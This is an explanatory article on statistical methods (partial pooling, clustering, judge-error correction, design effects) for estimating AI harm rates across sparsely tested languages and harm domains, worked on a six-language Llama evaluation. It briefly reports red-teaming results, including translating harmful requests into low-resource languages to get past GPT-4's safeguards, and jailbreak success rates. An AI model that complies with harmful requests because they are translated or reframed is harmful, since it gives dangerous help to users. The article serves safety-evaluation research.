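# Estimating AI harm rates for sparsely tested languages and domains with partial pooling and clustered coefficients

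## Why some languages and domains have too few test results

A safety evaluation sends a language model a set of test prompts, many of them requests for harmful help. A judge, either a person or a second language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The harm rate on a set of prompts is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe. For example, a model that gives 8 unsafe responses to 75 prompts has a harm rate of 10.7%.

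A single harm rate for the whole model is seldom enough, because a model may refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in Yoruba, or handle requests about weapons more carefully than requests about private data. Evaluators therefore split results by language and by domain, meaning a subject area of harm such as privacy or violent crime. A cell is one language within one domain, and a subgroup is any language, domain or cell that needs its own harm rate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends reporting by language and harm category instead of a single aggregate score.

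The direct estimate of a subgroup's harm rate is its number of unsafe responses divided by its number of prompts. This works well with hundreds of results but badly with five, and many subgroups have five or none. Statisticians address this in two broad ways. Hierarchical models pull every subgroup's rate toward a shared value, while clustered-coefficient models sort subgroups into groups that share the same parameters. Both use results from better-tested languages to estimate the rate for a thinly tested one, which improves the estimate if the languages are alike but makes it misleading if they are not.

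### Where the tests are, and what more would cost

Most of the world's languages are largely absent from safety testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test prompts) cover between 10 and 20 of more than 7,000 spoken languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 languages for XSafety, 12 for LinguaSafe, 14 for ML-Bench and 17 for PolygloToxicityPrompts. Even the international joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which had more than 6,000 prompts to translate, covered only ten languages.

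Most of the languages that get tested have plenty of digital text. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found 7 that centre on low-resource languages, which have little digital text. Languages with many speakers can also be low-resource. The 12 South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* (2026) have over 1.2 billion native speakers combined but still count as low-resource compared with English.

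In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 benchmarks of every kind, covering 219 languages. The best-resourced languages have tests in a median of 14 task categories, while low-resource languages typically have tests in one to three. They describe safety tests for low-resource languages as "effectively nonexistent". They report that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset, although the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22%.

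Checking translated test items is now a bigger obstacle than producing them. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, projected that a language model could translate 2,113 English test items into 11 languages for $97 to $145, depending on the model, or less than one cent per translated item. But in two of their seven source collections, 978 of 6,820 translations failed at first and needed repair, and an audit of all seven found that 1.2% of the accepted items were still in English. Bilingual reviewers have not yet checked the translated collection.

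Few people can do that review. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) call recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work "costly and slow". Mustafa and Wu cite one benchmark that paid professional adapters $19 to $54 an hour across 28 languages, and another that needed more than 20 institutions to cover 15 African languages. Automated reviewers may eventually lower the cost. In *Beyond Prompts*, by Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), automated reviewers matched expert translators at finding errors for about a twentieth of the cost, but the study used languages such as Russian, German and Chinese, for which human reviewers are easiest to find. The shortage is worse for the most dangerous domains, because a reviewer needs both native fluency and specialist training, in chemistry for example.

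Evaluators economise by testing few prompts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) began with a pilot of 15 prompts across five languages on one model, then moved to 100 Somali prompts that a native speaker had checked. Even in English, some domains get few prompts. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 prompts from a benchmark of about 15,000 "to control evaluation costs". The benchmark has 14 risk categories, so the sample averages about seven prompts per category.

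Testing those 14 categories in each of the 18 languages that Ma and colleagues used would make 252 cells. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, calculated that when the usual error rate is 10%, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting one that fares 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. For 252 cells, that means about 50,000 or 200,000 labelled responses per model, which nobody is likely to pay for each time a new model comes out.

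### Six languages, 75 prompts each

A small table from *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) illustrates the ideas from here on. Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, in English and five other languages. The test used 100 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests: 50 "standard" requests, 25 "contextual" ones, which come with background material, and 25 requests for copyrighted text. NLLB-200, a translation model, translated the prompts, and Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier, judged the responses. The run took about two hours on a laptop.

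Gaikwad left the copyright prompts out of the results because they turned out to measure ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. These counts come from the other 75 prompts per language.

| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Harm rate, all 75 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
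| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% | 4.6–18.0% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% | 5.5–19.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% | 5.5–19.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% | 4.6–18.0% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 2.9–14.7% |

Standard and contextual are prompt types, not domains in the strict sense, but we can treat them as domains here, which gives the table twelve cells.

No speaker of the five languages checked the translations, and one small classifier supplied every label. Yoruba's contextual rate of 24% rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker has read. Gaikwad compared two translation systems and found that dropping prompts on which they disagreed moved a language's rate by at most 2.4 points, but the classifier had no similar check. The table is good enough to show how the methods behave, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about Yoruba.

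### What a small count can establish

Suppose each response is unsafe with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of unsafe responses among *n* then follows the binomial distribution, and the observed share has mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a true rate of 10%, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points for 75 prompts and 13.4 points for 5. A model with that rate will give no unsafe responses in a five-prompt test 59% of the time, and in a 75-prompt test about once in 2,700 attempts.

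The familiar textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, breaks down on a row like English. With an observed share of zero, the estimated standard deviation is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a point. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard deviation from each candidate value of *p* instead of from the observed share. It keeps every *p* that satisfies

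|observed share − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When the observed share is zero, the upper limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The limit is 4.9% for English, with 0 of 75, and 13.3% for 0 of 25. For 0 of 5 it is about 43%, so a model that answers two in five harmful requests could still answer none of the five tested.

The rate for English probably does differ from the rate for the other five languages in the table. Those five together had 35 unsafe responses in 375, or 9.3%, against 0 in 75 for English. If the rates were equal, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be 0.0013 by Fisher's exact test. The test treats the 375 responses as independent, but they come from 75 prompts in five translations, so this figure is less certain than it looks.

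The highest and lowest rates among the other five languages are only 4 points apart. When Sabadin and colleagues simulated five groups with the same true rate of 10% and 100 cases each, chance alone produced an average gap of 6.9 points between the highest and lowest rates. The table therefore gives no sign that Swahili is worse than Tagalog, but it does not show that they are equal either, since their intervals run from about 3% to 20%.

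### Log-odds and coefficients

Most of the models for borrowing use log-odds instead of rates, because rates cannot go below 0 or above 1. If *p* is the rate of unsafe responses, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 10% has −2.20, and a rate of 1% has −4.60. Subtracting 15 points from a rate of 4% gives −11%, which is impossible, but any number on the log-odds scale converts back to a rate between 0 and 1.

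A regression model adds up effects on the log-odds scale, and a coefficient is the size of one effect. Across the five non-English languages, 11 of 250 standard prompts and 24 of 125 contextual prompts drew unsafe responses, which gives log-odds of −3.08 and −1.44. The coefficient for "contextual" is the difference, 1.64, so the odds of an unsafe response are about five times as high for a contextual prompt as for a standard one.

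Each language can have its own coefficients. Computed separately, the contextual coefficient is 0.78 for Bengali and 2.74 for Yoruba. The difference looks large, but it comes from only a handful of responses in each language. Fitting a clustered-coefficient model involves determining whether the two languages should share one value. English has a different problem because its observed rate is zero. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so a regression on the English results alone gives no finite estimate.

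### Why a fixed correction will not do

Evaluators can't test only in English and add a fixed correction for other languages, because the difference from English isn't constant. In an early result from 2023, recounted by Lemofouet and colleagues, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones. Later studies measured smaller gaps, including the 9 points in Gaikwad's table, but their models and prompts differ too much to show a single trend.

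Differences in harm rates between English and other languages also vary in direction. Neuwinger and colleagues ran HarmBench prompts in 60 languages on several open models. The harm rate of Olmo-3.1-32B rose from 0% on the original English prompts to an average of 13.7% on translated ones, while that of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. The direction can even change within one model. Al Sahili and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Gaikwad tested. On one set of harmful requests, it refused 94% in English and 74% in Turkish, but on a set of adversarial prompts, it refused 29% in English and 57% in Bengali. An estimate that borrows from other languages therefore has to base the size and direction of any adjustment on results for the same model and kind of prompt.

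### Four answers to the same table

Bias and variance both matter in choosing how to borrow. Bias is the average difference there would be between a method's estimates and the true rate over many repetitions of the test. Variance measures how much the estimates would scatter across those repetitions. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so a method with more bias can still have a lower expected squared error if its variance is low enough.

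| Approach | English | Swahili | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Complete pooling | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Partial pooling | between 0% and the common rate | between 10.7% and the common rate | between 6.7% and the common rate |
| Clustering (English alone, the other five together) | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Without pooling, each language keeps its direct estimate, which is unbiased under the binomial model but has a large variance when prompts are few. Complete pooling gives all six languages the overall rate of 35 in 450. This estimate has the smallest variance available, but its bias for each language is the full difference between that language's true rate and the common rate. Partial pooling combines each language's own results with those of the others, with weights that depend on how much data the language has and how much the true rates seem to vary. It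 adds a little bias but reduces variance considerably. Clustering has low variance and no bias if the members of a cluster truly share a rate, but the estimate for a language in the wrong cluster is biased by the full difference between its true rate and the cluster's.

Suppose the evaluator adds a seventh language and can run only five prompts in it. If its true rate is 12%, the direct estimate from those prompts will typically be off by about 15 points, while the non-English cluster's rate of 9.3% will be off by about 3. If the true rate is 40%, the direct estimate will typically be off by 22 points and the cluster's rate by 31. The cluster's Wilson interval of 6.8% to 12.7% would also make its rate look reliable for the new language. The five prompts would usually give some warning, since at a true rate of 40% there is only an 8% chance that none of them gets an unsafe response. Partial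 pooling keeps some of that warning, which is lost if the evaluator simply assigns the cluster's rate.

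## Define the harm rate and make the subgroups comparable

All four approaches start from counts of unsafe responses, such as 7 of 75 for Yoruba and 8 of 75 for Bengali. A statistical model fitted to these counts does not correct them if the judge missed half of the unsafe Yoruba responses or some Bengali prompts lost their harmful meaning in translation, and pooling carries the error into the estimates for other languages. Before pooling, the evaluator needs to decide what the rate measures and check that it measures the same thing in every subgroup.

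### These prompts, or all prompts like them

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a language model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test. The same distinction applies to harm rates. A benchmark harm rate averages the chance of an unsafe response over the prompts in the test, and a generalized harm rate averages it over the wider population of similar prompts.

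The two usually have similar estimates but different uncertainty. Suppose that a fifth of the prompts in some population draw an unsafe response half the time, and the rest never do. The harm rate is 10%, and the variance of a single response is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Of this, 0.04 comes from differences between prompts and 0.05 from differences between repeated responses to the same prompt. With *m* prompts and *k* responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.05/(*mk*) for the benchmark rate and 0.04/*m* + 0.05/(*mk*) for the generalized rate. For 75 prompts, the standard deviations are:

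| Responses per prompt | Benchmark harm rate | Generalized harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.3 points |

Repeating the prompts soon gives a precise estimate of the benchmark rate. It improves the estimate of the generalized rate much less, because the evaluator still has only 75 prompts from the population.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, on GPQA-Diamond some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same could happen with two languages, so an evaluator who reports that a model does worse in Swahili than in Tagalog should say which rate they compared.

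Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models for the second kind of rate. Adapted to harm, the simplest version is

log-odds of an unsafe response to prompt *i* in language *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ,

where *a*ⱼ is the language's own level and *b*ᵢ is the prompt's tendency to draw unsafe responses. The model treats the *b*ᵢ as draws from a shared distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its spread. On NIST's accuracy data, mixed models gave about the same estimates as simple averages but narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, and a normal distribution is a doubtful one for harm rates if most prompts never draw an unsafe response.

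The models also show how much results vary within and between questions. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their results on any one question were more consistent in the table task, but varied more from one question to the next. Two languages can likewise share a harm rate of 10% when a few prompts reliably produce harmful responses in one language and many prompts occasionally do so in the other.

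A generalized rate also needs a defined population. For Gaikwad's table, the wider population is HarmBench in translation, which may be quite different from the requests Yoruba speakers make.

### Equal attempts and equal prompts

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates, which are harm rates for prompts designed to get past safeguards. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the rates must be valid measurements of those quantities.

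An unequal number of attempts breaks the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The study sampled 392 responses per prompt for the first attack and counted the best one, but sampled only one response per prompt for the second. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best attack in a published comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

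Every language needs the same number of responses per prompt, but even then, counting only the worst response measures something different from the one-response harm rate. Suppose two languages both have a one-response harm rate of 10%. In the first, every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe response. In the second, a fifth of the prompts have a 50% chance and the rest have none. If a prompt counts as unsafe when any of five responses is unsafe, the rate is 41% for the first language and 19% for the second. Either definition is defensible, but all the rates in a table need to use the same one.

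The prompts must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Translation can also make a harmful prompt harmless in one language but not in another.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem repeatedly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports on their joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full test had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions), 148 on privacy,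 and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.

The Malay translation of a prompt about forging handwriting used "menyalin", or "copy", which sounds much more innocent. The Cantonese annotator judged responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired, so a request for the full text of "The Waste Land" no longer involved anything illegal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Knowledge tests have a similar problem. In *Global MMLU*, a translation of one such test into 42 languages, model rankings changed on the questions that annotators had marked as culturally sensitive.

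"The same prompt" can mean the same words or the same threat. The threat matters more when comparing languages. If a prompt doesn't convey the same threat in one language, it should come out of the set for every language so that the sets still match.

### What the joint exercise found

In a study by Vij and colleagues, human annotators rated an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model is which. The acceptance rate in every language was above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and within about 10 to 15 points of the rate in English. An acceptable response had to be relevant as well as safe, so the share rated unacceptable is close to a harm rate but not identical.

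Results varied more by category than those averages suggest. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with acceptability of about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Intellectual property was the strongest in most languages. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring below the best of them by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. French differed from English by about 1 point on average, but it scored 6 to 8 points higher on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points lower on jailbreaking. Kiswahili results differed between the two models by up to 31 points.

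Because of these differences, a language's overall rate depends on its mix of prompts. Cantonese and Farsi had only partial translations, with no jailbreaking prompts. Suppose a language had an unsafe rate of 50% on jailbreaking and 10% on everything else. Its overall rate would be 24% on the full set of 699 prompts but 10% without the jailbreaking prompts. Vij and colleagues allowed for this by leaving some partly translated languages out of their headline figures. An evaluator could also compute a rate for each category and apply the same category weights to every language. Gaikwad's table doesn't need this adjustment because every language has the same mix of prompts.

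Poor language ability can also make a model look safe. Many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. An evaluator should count irrelevant and incoherent responses separately and state whether they stay in the denominator. If 100 responses include 30 incoherent ones and 7 unsafe ones, the harm rate is 7% with the incoherent ones in the denominator and 10% without them. The 10% figure is a better guide to what may happen once the model learns the language.

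### When the judge is worse in one language

A third language model judged the responses in the joint exercise before human annotators reviewed them. An early account, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), reported that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but that the annotators then found discrepancies, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

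Vij and colleagues report that the judge disagreed with humans 18.9% of the time for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, 8.9% for Farsi, 8.3% for French, 6.7% for Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages. The French figure may reflect disagreement about refusals more than about safety, because the French team reports 97% agreement on whether responses were acceptable. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

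A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. The Japanese team published enough detail to check this for 400 responses from each model on one of the three datasets. Humans labelled 81 of the first model's responses unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. The judge never rejected a response that the humans accepted, so on its own it would have put the unacceptable rates at 10.3% and 2.8%, compared with 20.3% and 7.5% from the humans. The annotators could see the judge's labels, which probably made them agree with it more often.

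Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. The observed rate combines the unsafe responses it catches with the safe ones it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

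Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates their sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled. In the example below, two languages have the same true rate, but the judge's sensitivity is much lower in the second, about what it was in Japanese.

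| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Observed harm rate | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| Corrected with the language's own error rates | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with Language A's error rates | 20% | 10.9% |

Without the correction, B looks much safer than A. Calibrating the judge in A and reusing the result for B doesn't help. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates average 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and the reverse on the other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists consistency as a benefit of automated evaluation, but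 a judge given the same instructions everywhere can still make different errors in different subgroups.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for not identifying which gaps in the evidence more data would close. For judge error, the formula shows that more prompts narrow the interval around B's 11.6%, but only more human labels in that language can move the estimate closer to 20%.

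Those labels are hard to get in the subgroups where they are most needed. An evaluator who has people label 50 responses in B will find about ten unsafe ones, and if the judge catches five of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 24% to 76%. Even if the observed rate and specificity were known exactly, the corrected harm rate could be anywhere from 13% to 44%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. In B that quantity is 0.48, so the correction roughly doubles any error in the observed rate. If the quantity is zero, the judge is no better than guessing and the correction fails.

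The formula can also give a negative harm rate when the observed rate is very low. English had no unsafe responses in Gaikwad's table, but a judge with 98% specificity should flag about 2% of responses even if all are safe, so the formula's estimate for English is negative. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but the interval still matters more than the point estimate.

The correction also treats the human labels as correct. Most languages in the joint exercise had few annotators, and Telugu had one. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in content, but the rest may have come from the annotators.

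### When tests repeat each other

The formulas for a standard deviation and a Wilson interval assume independent tests. Repeated responses to one prompt are not independent, because some prompts are more likely than others to draw unsafe responses. The design effect measures the cost. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent tests. If the tests come in groups of *k* and two results from the same group have correlation ρ, then

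design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

In the earlier example of 75 prompts with ten responses each, the correlation between responses to the same prompt is the between-prompt share of the variance, 0.04/0.09 = 0.44. The design effect for the generalized rate is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.44 = 5, so the 750 responses carry as much information as 150 independent ones. If an evaluator enters them into a partial-pooling model as 750 independent responses, the model overstates the precision of that language's own result fivefold and pulls the estimate too little toward those of the other languages. Including a random effect for each prompt prevents this. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes one in all its models because it used the same prompts across several conditions and runs.

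Translations of the same prompt also form a group. If results for two translations of a prompt in Gaikwad's table had a correlation of 0.25, the design effect for the five non-English languages together would be 2. The interval for their shared rate would then widen from 6.8–12.7% to 5.9–14.4%.

When comparing two languages, however, shared prompts help because a prompt's difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. The evaluator can look at the prompts whose outcomes differ between the languages. In the joint exercise's Korean jailbreaking tests, 127 differences from English came from the content of the responses. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. If the languages were equally vulnerable, a split this uneven would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

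Resampling the data is one way to account for both dependence and judge error in an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using a language model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew whole papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. For harm rates, the evaluator would draw whole prompts, each with all its translations and repeats.

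Near-duplicate prompts are harder to handle because nobody has labelled the groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) infers them from the text. The method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts with similar embeddings. All prompts in a group share one success rate, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The number of groups is unknown, so the method tries many values and weights each by how well it explains the results. The overall rate is the unweighted average of the group rates, so forty versions of one attack in the same group count no more than a single prompt in its own group.

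The tests covered four sets of attacks and two small language models, with 25 responses per prompt. Treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and the grouped model cut the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. On one attack set, the simple averages were 31% for one language model and 21% for the other, while one version of the grouped model gave 26% and 24%. With groups drawn by people, the estimates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order, so the choice of groups can matter as much as the correction.

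HarmBench, the source of Gaikwad's prompts, showed only mild grouping. On a scale where 0.5 means no grouping and 1 means strong grouping, its standard prompts scored 0.63 and its contextual prompts 0.66, while the four attack sets scored 0.73 to 0.88.

The grouped model's intervals suit a benchmark harm rate, because the model averages over the groups in the test and does not allow for groups that the test missed. This is why, on the attack set with the changed comparison, the interval for the first model shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the correction had reduced the number of independent samples. For a generalized rate, the evaluator would have to add a term for the spread between groups, as a mixed model does for prompts.

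## Pull each language's rate toward a common mean

The simplest borrowing model treats languages as draws from a shared distribution, just as a mixed model treats prompts. Each language *j* has a true harm rate θⱼ, which varies around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, the between-group spread. The rate observed in testing varies around θⱼ with a sampling variance *v*ⱼ that depends on the number of prompts. This is a one-way hierarchical model because it groups the results only by language.

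The model assumes that the languages are exchangeable, meaning that before testing we have no reason to expect a higher rate in one language than in another. This assumption is reasonable for Hindi and Bengali but doubtful for English because, as Gaikwad points out, the standard safety benchmarks are in English.

### The weight on a language's own results

Partial pooling estimates each language's rate as

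estimate = *w* × own rate + (1 − *w*) × common mean,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. To find the best *w*, suppose for now that μ, τ and *v* are known. The error of the estimate has two parts:

error = *w* × (own rate − true rate) + (1 − *w*) × (common mean − true rate).

The first part is sampling noise, with variance *v*. The second comes from the language's distance from the mean, which has variance τ². The two are independent, so the expected squared error is

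*w*²*v* + (1 − *w*)²τ².

A larger *w* lets in more noise, and a smaller one ignores more of the real difference between languages. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *wv* = (1 − *w*)τ², and therefore

*w* = τ²/(τ² + *v*).

With this weight, the expected squared error is *wv*, compared with *v* for the direct estimate. If *w* is 0.4, partial pooling removes 60% of the expected squared error, provided the model is right.

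The number of prompts enters through *v* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Testing fewer prompts raises *v* but does not change how much languages really differ, so *w* falls. Substituting for *v* gives

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *m*), with *m* = *p*(1 − *p*)/τ².

The common mean therefore gets as much weight as *m* test prompts in the language itself. If languages differ a lot, *m* is small and even a short test outweighs the mean. If they barely differ, *m* may be in the thousands.

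### Six languages, then a seventh

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate μ and τ from the same table. The method of moments estimates them by matching the variance in the data to the variance the model predicts. Observed rates vary both because true rates differ and because each test is a sample, so their expected variance is τ² + *v*.

The six rates in Gaikwad's table have a mean of 7.8% and a variance of 0.00167. At that mean, the sampling variance for 75 prompts is 0.078 × 0.922/75 = 0.00096. Using English's own rate of 0% would make its sampling variance zero, so its rate would not be pooled. Subtracting 0.00096 from the total variance leaves τ² = 0.00071, a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so *w* = 0.00071/0.00167, or about 0.43. The last row of the table below is for an invented language with five prompts, none of which drew an unsafe response.

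| Language | Unsafe responses | Direct estimate | Weight *w* | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0% | 0.43 | 4.5% |
| Hindi | 7 of 75 | 9.3% | 0.43 | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 8 of 75 | 10.7% | 0.43 | 9.0% |
| Bengali | 8 of 75 | 10.7% | 0.43 | 9.0% |
| Yoruba | 7 of 75 | 9.3% | 0.43 | 8.4% |
| Tagalog | 5 of 75 | 6.7% | 0.43 | 7.3% |
| Seventh language (invented) | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.05 | 7.4% |

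The five similar languages move by less than two points, which is sensible given how noisy their rates are. English moves too far, from 0% to 4.5%. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound for 0 of 75 is 3.9%, the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)⁷⁵ = 0.05. (The Wilson limit of 4.9% is higher mainly because it belongs to a two-sided interval.) A model with a true rate of 4.5% would give no unsafe responses to 75 prompts only about 3% of the time. Fisher's test also found a clear difference between English and the other five languages together. Partial pooling overrides that evidence because its formula uses only the overall scatter of the six rates and ignores the fact that the outlier is English.

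For the seventh language, the sampling variance is 0.0143, about 20 times τ². Its own data therefore get a weight of about 0.05, and the estimate of 7.4% comes almost entirely from the common mean. Even if all five responses had been unsafe, the same mean and spread would have given an estimate of only 12.1%. According to the model, the typical error of the estimate is 2.6 points, compared with 12 for the direct estimate. But that figure depends on the seventh language resembling the first six. With a spread of 2.7 points, a language with a true rate of 40% would be 12 standard deviations above the mean, so the model gives such a rate almost no probability, based on data from six languages.

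Another option is to publish nothing. The evalstats package, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. An evaluator who needs a figure for the seventh language can report 7.4%, but should label it as a prediction from other languages.

### A promise about the total error

Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when someone estimates several unrelated averages at once, the direct estimates are not the best available. In 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a simple formula that does better by pulling each estimate toward a value chosen in advance. For three or more independent, normally distributed estimates with the same known variance, the formula lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. Pulling toward the mean of the estimates instead requires at least four.

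In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) derived the formula from the hierarchical model above and tested it on baseball. They used 18 players' batting averages (the share of attempts that end in a hit) after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. The weight on a player's own average was only 0.21. On a scale that gave every player roughly the same sampling variance, pooling reduced total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, and the pooled estimate was closer than the direct one for 15 of the 18.

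Roberto Clemente was one of the three exceptions. Efron and Morris had included him because he was known to be an unusually good hitter. He averaged .400 in his first 45 attempts. The formula predicted that he would then average .290, but he averaged .346. His position among the players was much like English's among the six languages.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the total error. Efron and Morris note that a single group's expected squared error can be as much as *k*/4 times that of its direct estimate, where *k* is the number of groups. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.5% in English and 9.3% in each of the other five languages, and *w* is still 0.43. Partial pooling then reduces the total expected squared error by about 30%. The typical error for each of the five falls from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0, while the error for English rises from 0.8 to 4.3.

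A safety evaluator may care less about total error across languages than about the worst language. If one language had a much higher harm rate than the rest, the same formula would pull its estimate down and make the model look safer there than it is. To limit this, Efron and Morris capped how far any estimate could move, and later models limit borrowing for outliers more flexibly.

Efron and Morris also extended the method to groups of different sizes, using infection rates for the parasite *Toxoplasma* in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, with a standard deviation of 30 points. After pooling, it was only 3.5% above and dropped from first place to twelfth. The second city, at 21% above with a standard deviation of 4 points, fell only to 19% and moved into first place. A ranking of languages can change in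 the same way when some have far fewer prompts than others.

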